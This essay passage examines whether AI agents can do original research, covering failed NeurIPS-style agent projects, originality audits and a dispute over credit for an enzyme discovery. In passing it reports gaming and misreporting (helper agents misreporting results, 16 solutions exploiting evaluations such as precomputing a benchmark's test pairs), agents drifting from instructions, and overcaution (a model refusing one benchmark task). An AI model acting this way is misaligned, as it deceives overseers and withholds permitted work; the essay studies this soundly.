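The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found five recurring problems, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by team members in AI as Normal Technology.

Both agents had poor judgement about what makes a result worth publishing. They tested hypotheses on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and treated failures as final, but small tests often miss real effects. If a test detects a true effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops each hypothesis after one failed test will discard 70% of its true hypotheses. Both agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, so they dropped those first and ended up with their weakest.

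They also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked traits, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and made smaller claims, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or reframed the question. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

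Neither agent could backtrack properly. The alarm agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it tried to show that no such alarm could exist instead of looking for a seventh approach. It could have given the question to a helper agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely did this. The design may have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure.

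The agents managed time and money badly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and don't account for their own ability to reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

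Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both final papers broke the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review. When an agent's record of its work becomes too long, the software condenses the older parts, which can weaken or remove instructions.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical problem they couldn't solve was the fault in OpenClaw. Before the runs, 12 of the project's collaborators made predictions. Nearly all of those who predicted whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors expected that they would. The median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

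The agents were also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to hide or distort results to get a better review. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

#### A second model

Opus 4.8 might have failed because OpenClaw suited it badly, so the team repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by using a real dataset of changed conditions early on, but it had many of the same problems. Its experiments were too small, it made no new contribution, and it again reported a negative result.

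The GPT agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent nearly all of the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on going through hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. The team argues that more resources wouldn't have helped the Claude agents, since they didn't use what they had. That argument doesn't apply to the GPT agent, which might have done better with more money or a better plan for spending it.

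### How much two questions can show

Two rejections are a small sample. A system that succeeded half the time would still fail both questions a quarter of the time. Repeating one question with another model adds some confidence about that question, but not about others.

The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and had their own answers to compare them with. Some of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But the faults the reviewers describe are specific, and the AI reviewers listed many of them too, so it seems unlikely that bias led the reviewers to judge two good papers as bad.

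The lack of a human comparison is a bigger gap. The original authors had worked for months and used far more GPU time, and nobody gave a competent researcher from outside the project the same question, six days and the same budget. Such a person might well have failed too, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions, even after months of work. The study shows that these agents can't do in a week what good researchers do in several months, but not that they are worse than people under equal conditions. Its results also don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra, but the team plans more runs with newer ones.

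People chose the problems, so the study didn't test that part of ingenuity. The agents came up with respectable hypotheses but did badly at selecting which ideas to keep and at interpreting weak results. This suggests that a lack of research taste held them back more than a lack of ideas did, though none of the hypotheses was anywhere near as original as the transformer.

The team doesn't agree on the cause. Some members blame a lack of creativity, while others blame bad reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion. The difference matters for Premise 2. If agents only get stuck, better software might be enough, for example by making them start over after several bad reviews. Giving models the ability to reframe a question would be much harder if they don't already have it.

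The agents' AI reviewers were better at finding faults than the agents were at fixing them. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train agents by rewarding good research in reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek rewarded correct answers. But the reviewers in this study saw only bad papers and rejected nearly all the drafts, so they might have rejected a good one too.

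### Anthropic's alignment researchers

Anthropic reported a more favourable result in August 2026. Its automated alignment researchers, agents that look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend, mitigated all ten failures that Anthropic had set as targets. Anthropic also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, but cautioned that the comparison has limits.

The ten-out-of-ten result is evidence against a general inability to do research. The difference is most likely due to the kind of problem. When an agent is asked to fix a known failure in a model, somebody has already decided what is wrong, and the agent can usually check whether a change has made the failure less common. The agents doing NeurIPS-style research had to decide for themselves what a convincing answer would look like, and they failed at this step.

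A count of mitigated failures doesn't show whether a method contains a new concept or applies a known one well. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that only three of 252 agent solutions to scored tasks still counted as novel after people checked them.

### Nearly a thousand agents

A community of agents might succeed where individual agents would fail, because members could pursue what others had dropped and point out each other's mistakes. From August to November 2026, 35 laboratories tried such a community on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss new papers. People ran the laboratories and chose the broad themes, models and budgets. The 936 agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, and each typically led one study from start to finish. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the agents exchanged about 9,500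 messages and published 936 studies in 12 weeks, mainly on computational topics such as the further training of language models.

Two AI judges then scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human ones, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the average scores out of 10:

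| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Another comparison in the same study found a much larger gap in novelty. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. If those percentages are roughly right, the judges' novelty scores barely reflected a fourfold difference. AI judges may be poor at telling a new concept from a well-presented variation, which would also weaken the favourable verdicts on Fujimura's papers.

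The agents' high score for rigour needs a similar caveat. When agents reviewed one another's papers by reading only the text, they missed errors in the code. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that rerunning the code and examining the data to check important criticisms changed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The article doesn't make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', but either way, reading a paper was a poor guide to whether its results would hold up.

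The agents showed signs of a healthy research culture. They publicly withdrew mistaken claims before publication and reported negative results as often as positive ones. One laboratory started a journal whose AI reviewers ran the code as well as reading the paper, which caught errors that reading alone had missed. A community of agents may therefore be able to correct some of its own errors if its members check one another's experiments.

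The agents were less successful at finding new directions. Without human guidance, they mostly worked with small, freely available models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. This may partly be because people had set the budgets and small models are cheap to experiment on. The laboratories also reported their own level of human involvement, so some of the better ideas may have had more human help than reported.

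Merton's idea was that many lesser scientists can replace one genius, and the 936 agents are the closest thing so far to a test of it using machines. They covered a similar range of topics to people but introduced far fewer new concepts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites another study in which teams of agents did worse than their best member. Agents built on a few similar models may share blind spots. If so, adding more agents would help much less than adding the same number of people.

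## How original the agents' solutions are

The AI judges' scores in the alphaXiv experiment barely reflected how much more original the human papers were. An originality audit relies less on overall impressions, because the auditors look for precedents. They collect agents' solutions, search the literature for the main components of each, and classify each solution by what they find.

The result depends heavily on how auditors carry out these steps. An audit of final solutions misses any bold idea that an agent tried and dropped. If auditors search only earlier work on the same task, a method borrowed from another field will look new. They also have to decide how much a component must differ from its nearest precedent to count as new, and their thresholds vary widely.

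### Separating research from coding

The most informative audit is part of *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for research taste. *TasteVal* measures how well models design experiments and interpret the results when somebody else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance. In a sample task that they wrote but did not use, the goal is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the model's average loss is the score.

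Most earlier benchmarks tested research judgement and coding skill together. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words and never sees the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results. Other models check the messages in both directions, partly to stop the Coder from suggesting what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

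Splitting the directing from the coding doesn't seem to hold models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, it scored about the same as when it directed a separate Coder.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and then directed the same Coder with the same budget. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

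### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn express a model's taste as a saving in computation. To compare two runs, they take the final score of the worse run and find how much GPU time each run needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours and finishes with a score of 1, while the model reaches 1 after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2, however much it improves afterwards. If a weaker model finishes with 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 10, the weaker model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The averages across runs and tasks are geometric, so multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

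Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed less than half as much experimental computing time as the best expert. GPT-6 Astra's multiplier was 1.6, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If real laboratories saw the same trend, some forecasts of AI progress would move earlier.

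The 2.3 figure for Opus 5.5 has some weaknesses. The model refused one of the eight tasks, though leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. The figure is also partly converted from a comparison with Opus 5.0, whose own level relative to the experts is an estimate. Opus 5.5's advantage was mostly speed, and its final improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only about 14% larger than the experts'.

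The tasks also come with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Having such a score may help explain why models can beat experts on these tasks when Kirgis and colleagues' agents did so badly on unscored questions.

Even with a clear score, models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

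### None of 540

For the audit, Jaffe and Sherburn used four classes. The examples below are made up and refer to the task of selecting web pages.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | A published quality filter with a stricter cutoff |
| Composed | Joins published components in a new combination, using each essentially as published | That filter plus a published rule for balancing languages |
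| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | A filter rebuilt to favour pages unlike those already chosen |
| Invented | Contains at least one structural component that is not in the literature | A way of selecting text with no published counterpart |

They took 30 submissions from each of 18 models, 540 in all. The sample covered good, middling and poor runs, and included only submissions that a model had chosen as its official entry. Claude Fable 5.0 labelled each submission and could take up to 100 steps to search the web for precedents.

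It labelled none of the 540 as Invented. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most from better runs were Composed. Modified submissions made up no more than one in 30 from older models but were more common from the newest ones. Final submissions could leave out new ideas that an agent had tried and dropped, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had labels assigned to about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones. None of these experiments was labelled Invented either.

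This is weaker support for Premise 2 than it looks, because the human experts had invented nothing either. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled the experts' official submissions too, and 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified.

Neither the experts nor the agents invented anything, and a likely explanation is that the tasks gave them little reason to. With 40 hours on one GPU and a score to maximise, combining proven methods is the sensible strategy. A new component might take most of that time to get working and then score lower than a well-tuned standard one. If the experts had invented something in a quarter of their runs, the agents' failure to do so would point to a missing ability.

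The agents' record is still compatible with Premise 2, because nothing in it suggests that they would invent more under better conditions. But it doesn't show whether they were unable to invent or had no need to. A fairer test would use tasks on which people sometimes invent something when given the same time and equipment.

### How much a zero can rule out

A run of failures sets an upper limit on how often success occurs. If each submission had an independent chance *p* of being Invented, the chance of finding none in 540 would be

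(1 − *p*)^540

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0055, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.6%, or roughly one Invented submission in 180. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives almost the same answer.

The submissions aren't independent, although the calculation assumes they are. They come from about 140 pairings of a model with a task, around four from each. If a model tends to solve the same task in much the same way each time, there are effectively only about 140 observations, and the bound rises to about 2%. If the task determines whether any model invents anything, there are effectively only eight observations, one per task, and the bound is 31%.

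The 0.6% is also an average over 18 models, many of them much weaker than the current best. For Opus 5.5 alone, the result is none in 30, which gives an upper bound of about 10%.

Fable's labels are another weak point, because Jaffe and Sherburn report no comparison with human ones. Fable could be too strict, since a patient search finds forerunners for almost any method. Given the transformer, for example, it might cite Schmidhuber's 1992 network and label the design Modified. If Fable recognised only one real invention in four, the bound would be four times as high. Researchers could check this by giving Fable well-known inventions, along with only the literature that existed before them, and counting how many it recognised.

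The 1,600 extra experiments provide less evidence than 1,600 independent ones would, because experiments within a run usually build on each other. The best models proposed about 24 experiments per run, so the 1,600 may come from fewer than 100 runs.

The sample of human experts is even smaller, at 24 runs, so the 8% classed as Modified are about two submissions. Finding no inventions in 24 runs puts an upper bound of about 12% on the experts' rate of invention. If they invented something in one run out of ten, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing no inventions in this sample. The audit therefore doesn't establish that agents and experts invent equally rarely.

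Conceptual breakthroughs are far rarer than new components. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year and has one breakthrough every two and a half years, or one per 25,000 papers. To show with 95% confidence that agents fall short of that rate, auditors would need to examine about 75,000 independent solutions and find no breakthrough. An audit of a few hundred solutions would therefore provide little evidence about whether agents match people at producing ideas like the transformer.

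### Three novel solutions and sixteen exploits

In a larger set of tasks, auditors did call a few solutions novel. For *Beyond Final Scores*, seven models each attempted 36 tasks three times. The tasks ranged from training models to speeding up ordinary software. The auditors kept the best of each three attempts, which left 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted these into eight categories using the code, its history and the agent's notes. The largest category contained 111 solutions, each of which added several known optimisations to a standard approach.

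People then reviewed every solution that Opus had called novel, and kept the label for three:

- In one task, the agent had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored parameters. The usual method ranks parameters by how strongly they affect the loss. LongCat-2.0 instead found a few bits in the batch normalisation layers that act as a bottleneck for the whole network.
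- Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame in a sequence of images by estimating how things were moving and warping the picture to match.
- GLM-5.2 built a circuit for comparing numbers that needs no spare working bits.

None of these solutions introduced a new basic technique. The agent understood the problem in an unusual way, which led it to use familiar parts in a way that the standard approach doesn't suggest. This is a modest kind of reframing, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents had trouble doing.

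None of the three came from the models with the best scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With only three cases, this could easily be chance.

Another 16 solutions exploited the evaluation, and half of those came from GPT-5.5. One task was to write a fast program that counts the edits needed to turn one text into another, for a million pairs of texts. In one solution, the agent worked out how the testing program generated its random pairs, recreated all of them during the warm-up and calculated the answers before the timer started. This was ingenious and unlike any standard method, but it didn't speed up the intended calculation. An audit that rewarded any departure from normal practice would have counted it as creative, so *Beyond Final Scores* never labels an exploit as novel.

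The same rules required Opus to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure. People checked only the solutions Opus had labelled novel, so they could remove false claims of novelty but not find novel solutions that Opus had labelled ordinary. The true number of novel solutions may therefore be higher than three.

### New to the competition

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) got what looks like the opposite result. They gave agents ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models, and found that GPT-5's solutions were more novel than those of human gold medallists.

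They compared each solution with the public notebooks for the same competition, which numbered between 877 and 3,747. Software found the most similar notebooks, and GPT-5 rated how much the solution differed from them on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5's own solutions averaged 1.42, and the gold medallists' averaged 0.74. Solutions by the smaller model Qwen3-32B scored about the same as the medallists'.

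The novelty did not improve accuracy. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs scored high enough for any medal, and changes in the novelty of its solutions from one attempt to the next were almost unrelated to changes in its results. Among people, solutions were more novel at each higher medal level, from bronze to silver to gold. In one GPT-5 run on diseased cassava leaves, the agent reached the top novelty rating on its fourth solution, kept refining that approach, and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

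To check what the ratings measured, Bhushan and colleagues also rated solutions written for a different kind of competition, such as a text-analysis program entered in an image contest. These averaged 2.39. The agents' real solutions scored well below that, which the researchers took as reassurance that those solutions weren't just randomly different. But the result also shows that a high rating means little, because a sensible program for the wrong problem scored higher than everything else.

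A textbook method also counts as novel on this measure if no contestant used it. The medallists were at a disadvantage because their notebooks date from after the competitions ended. By then they could study everyone else's methods and had good reason to adopt what had worked.

Because GPT-5 was rating its own solutions, Bhushan and colleagues tested it for bias. Three trained people had rated how much each of 300 attempts differed from the agent's earlier ones, and GPT-5's ratings agreed with theirs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. GPT-5 also rated its own work no more generously than another model did. But it is easier to spot a change from an agent's last few attempts than a departure from thousands of notebooks.

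### Counting differences part by part

Overall ratings are hard to check, so Yang and colleagues used a more mechanical method in their study, which found that 96.8% of agents' methods fell within human design spaces. They split 327 human entries on six tasks into modules, such as preparing the data or combining several predictions, and listed the options people had used for each. Language models did most of the sorting, and human experts reviewed the lists and a sample of the agents' methods.

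The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. If a human method uses options A, B and C in its three modules, and an agent's uses A, B and D, the distance is 1. By this measure, 45% of the agents' methods were identical to some human method, and another 28% differed from the closest human method in only one module. The measure ignores settings and small differences in code.

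The agents searched for existing methods for the task in only two of the 60 test configurations with internet access, so they were probably relying on what their models had learned in training.

Just 23 methods didn't fit the modules at all, and none of them ranked in the top quarter for its task. Agents equalled or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 configurations, always by combining the predictions of several models.

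A method can fall inside these spaces and still contain something new. If an agent fills an existing module with an option nobody has used, Yang and colleagues add the option to the list and count the method as inside. Under this rule, the transformer might have counted as a translation system with an unusual option in its encoder and decoder. There is also no human figure to compare with the 96.8%, because Yang and colleagues built the spaces from the human methods, so those methods had to fit. To get one, they could have built the spaces from methods published before 2022, for example, and checked how many later human methods fell outside.

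### Why the results differ

The audits disagree mainly because they compare solutions with different things.

| Audit | What solutions were compared with | Who judged | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Published literature | Claude Fable 5.0 | 0 of 540 Invented | None Invented in 24 runs |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | Standard methods for the task | Claude Opus 4.8; people checked its novel cases | 3 of 252 novel | Not audited |
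| Bhushan and colleagues | Notebooks from the same competition | GPT-5 | 1.42 out of 4 (GPT-5) | 0.74 out of 4 (gold medallists) |
| Yang and colleagues | Modules from 327 human entries | Language models, with human review | 3.2% outside the human spaces | None outside, by construction |

A solution looks more original when it is compared with a narrower range of work. Kimi's method for predicting images counted as novel because it was unusual for that task. But the method estimates motion, which is an old technique in computer vision, so Fable would probably have classified the same solution as Composed or Modified.

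Chance is a less likely explanation. If three novel solutions were distributed at random among the 792 solutions in the two audits that counted them, all three would be among the 252 only about 3% of the time. The choice of tasks may also matter, because a puzzle about flipping bits allows more unexpected tricks than a standard training problem.

All four audits classify a solution by its components or its distance from earlier work, and neither is a good guide to its importance. By TasteVal's definitions, AlexNet would probably be Composed, since nearly all of its components already existed. ResNet would be Modified, because it simplified a known kind of connection. The transformer would be at least Modified, and Invented only if the labeller accepted multi-head attention as a new component. Lion, an optimizer that changed the field very little, would get the same label as ResNet.

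## Deciding whose idea it was

The auditors in these studies knew whether an agent or a person had directed the work. But at AI companies, people and models now do much of the research together. For example, a researcher suggests a direction, a model proposes six experiments, the researcher picks one, and the model explains the result. If a breakthrough results, people who accept Premise 2 can credit the researcher, and people who reject it can credit the model.

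Deciding whose idea it was requires a rule for credit, and extreme rules don't help. If any human contribution makes an idea human, Premise 2 can never be false, because people built the model and wrote most of what it learned from. A rule that credits the machine for any contribution would let a model refute the premise just by fixing a bug.

### One result, several originators

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR,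 the microbial system that biologists adapted to edit genes. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims to have discovered only the pattern.

The credit depends on which of the four parts of ingenuity we treat as decisive.

| Part | What happened, by Anthropic's account | Originator if this part decides |
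|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Scientists decided to look for new reverse transcriptases and supplied five examples | Anthropic's scientists |
| Forming the idea | An agent noticed the repeats and connected them with the enzyme | Claude |
| Selecting what to pursue | Agents examined promising candidates, and the list shrank from 3,500 to 20 | Claude, unless people made the final cut |
| Interpreting the result | Agents suggested hypotheses and scientists ran laboratory tests, but nobody knows what the system does | Both, or nobody yet |

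Some biologists think the last part matters most. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange gene next to a cluster of repeats is often the easy part. Others object to calling an AI system a discoverer at all, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. That is a fair description of science, but human discoverers also depend on collaborators and tools.

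### The dispute over the enzymes

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, gives his timeline. He came across the enzymes in 2022. The next year, a company he had advised filed a patent that covered them and named him as a co-inventor. His team found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The team had not published this finding but had shared it with Claude, which Mestre used for coding, drafting and administration. He had also given the model drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

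Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic used his work.

Mestre's claim to have been first looks strong. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and another scientist, Seth Shipman, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years. It is much harder to tell whether Claude found the pattern independently. Mestre doubts that agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly. But 950 agents working for 21 hours is almost 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

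Mestre was also struck that Claude had used data from the same 2022 experiment as his team. That experiment recorded all the viral RNA in a microbe infected by the relevant kind of virus, so it was a natural place for anyone to look. Mestre acknowledges that "coincidences happen" and that people in his field do much the same things. Claude and his team may have reached the same idea independently, which would make it one of Merton's multiples.

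If Claude found the pattern without help, that is enough to support a claim about its ability, even though Mestre already knew of the pattern. If his findings reached the model, the result is no evidence of ability. Neither case would refute Premise 2, because a pattern in DNA is not a new concept. But the same uncertainty would arise over a new concept, and it has already arisen in mathematics. After OpenAI claimed to have solved a long-standing puzzle, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI to work on the same puzzle.

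### What the laboratories publish

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

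Anthropic worked this out from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

Even if Claude led all of the work, Premise 2 could still be true, because the person who writes the prompt may put the decisive idea in it. The index also counts work, and having an idea takes very little of it. Suppose a project consists of 10,000 equally weighted tasks, one of which is to think of replacing recurrence with attention. If a machine took over that task, the index would rise by 0.01 percentage points.

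In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale systems up. They had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

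OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is weak evidence that agents contribute few ideas, because a proposal to drop recurrence takes one sentence, while the code to test it takes thousands of lines. Counting interventions has a similar problem, since a person who stepped in may have supplied the key idea or only corrected a file name. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and warns that the easiest ones to collect are hard to interpret.

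METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and found that staff used models mainly as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

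This conclusion comes closer to the question of credit than either company's figures do, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others speed up. Staff opinion can't replace that evidence. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

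### A record made at the time

A provenance record would follow individual ideas instead of averaging over all the work. For each important idea, it should contain:

- the date, the exact words in which the idea first appeared, and the person or system that proposed it;
- everything the agent had received by then, including prompts, examples, files and search results;
- the alternatives, and who chose between them;
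- who designed the tests and who interpreted the results;
- the version of the model and the data its developer trained it on.

A workable rule would be to credit an idea to whoever first stated the step the result depends on, unless that step was already in something they had been given. For the transformer, this means crediting Uszkoreit with dropping recurrence and Shazeer with multi-head attention. The footnote to the transformer paper is a simple record of who proposed what, but the team compiled it at the end.

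In the enzyme case, an examiner would start with the prompts, whose exact wording Anthropic's report leaves out. The examiner would then find the earliest mention of the repeats in the agents' logs and list what the agent that made it had read by then. They would also search the training data for Mestre's sequences and for "jumbotrons", his team's nickname for the enzymes. If neither turned up, there would be a strong case that Claude had found the pattern independently. If the nickname did turn up, the examiner would have to find out whether it came from a private conversation or a public source.

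Companies won't publish such records in full, and users wouldn't want them to. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators could examine a disputed case in confidence. To show that nobody had edited the log later, the company could deposit a digital fingerprint of it each day, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if even one character is changed.

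The record will always be less complete for people than for agents. A researcher may have an idea in the shower, or read a model's suggestion and remember it a week later as their own. Writing short, dated notes before each session with a model would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Researchers also can't tell from a log whether a contribution was needed. When an agent did the work, they can test this by rerunning the agent without that contribution. If 18 of 20 new runs found the repeats without the scientists' five examples, the examples hardly mattered, but if only two did, whoever chose the examples deserves much of the credit.

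### People, agents and mixed teams

Records can show where an idea came from, but not what would have happened without the people or without the machines. A controlled trial could show that by randomly assigning open problems in machine learning to people alone, agents alone and mixed teams.

Anthropic has run something similar on a small scale. In Project Fetch, it randomly assigned teams of employees to work with or without Claude on getting a robot dog to find and retrieve a beach ball. It later gave Claude some of the same tasks to do alone. The project covered all three kinds of team, but not at the same time, and the solution to the problem was easy to recognise.

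A trial of research ideas would need more safeguards. Every team should get the same computing budget for experiments, and the organisers should record each team's full costs, including salaries and running the agents. People working alone would be at a disadvantage if they had to write all the code themselves. The organisers could avoid this by following Jaffe and Sherburn and giving every team the same coding agent, which would run experiments but not suggest any. They could assign a problem to half the teams and let the other half choose one within a broad area, since choosing a good problem is part of ingenuity.

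Each team would submit one result, so that agents could not win by producing hundreds of papers and showing the best. Editors would put the papers into a common style, and human experts would judge them without knowing which kind of team had produced them. The judges would need to read the papers and rerun the code. The organisers would check after two years and again after five which ideas other researchers had adopted, and would keep the authorship secret until then if they could.

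| Comparison | Sense of "necessary" it tests | What would count against that sense |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone, judged by themselves | Impossible in principle; beyond present systems | One breakthrough with a record showing that nobody supplied the idea |
| Agents alone and people alone | Better or cheaper from people | Agents do as well for the same computation and no more money |
| Mixed teams and agents alone | Better from people, in the weaker sense that they still add something | Mixed teams do no better than agents |
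| Mixed teams and people alone | None; it measures how much AI helps people | Not applicable |

The trial can't show whether people still supply the ideas in practice, because the organisers decide who takes part. Only provenance records from ordinary research can show that. If the agents fail, the claims about ability would also remain open, since a later attempt might succeed.

Conceptual breakthroughs are so rare that the comparisons would have to count something more common, such as new methods that other groups adopt. If 20% of human teams and 5% of agent teams produced one, the trial would need about 75 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About ten of each would be enough if the gap were as wide as the one the alphaXiv study found between human and agent papers in new methods and concepts.

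### Agents that learned from human papers

The trial would compare what each team adds to the same published literature, so the ideas already in that literature would not count as human help. One objection is that no agent ever works alone, because everything it knows comes from people. But human researchers also learn from other people's papers, and the transformer's inventors hadn't invented attention. If earlier human ideas counted as help, Premise 2 would be true of any system that had read a paper, and would establish only the undisputed point that past ingenuity was necessary.

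Whether an idea counts as the agents' own depends on whether they have seen the answer. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) separates its agents' general training from the test answers. The agents practised on 14,500 machine-learning papers from 2026. For each paper, they saw only the problem and the difficulty to overcome, wrote a proposal, and were rewarded partly for matching what the human authors had done. The test used 277 other papers from the same period. The agents had no internet access and could search only literature from before 2026.

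That separation is imperfect, because the practice papers come from the same months as the test papers and may contain related ideas. In the three-way trial, the organisers could fix every model's version before choosing the problems, and use only unsolved problems. They would also have to exclude any problem on which somebody had shared unpublished progress with a chatbot, as Mestre did, unless the developer could show that the material had not been used for training.

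Agents might still depend on people in the longer run if, like Prime Intellect's, they need a steady supply of new human work. The trial could test this by continuing for several rounds, with the agent-only teams reading one another's results but no new human work. If those teams stopped finding new ideas while the human teams kept finding them, that would be much better evidence for Premise 2 than a poor result in the first round.

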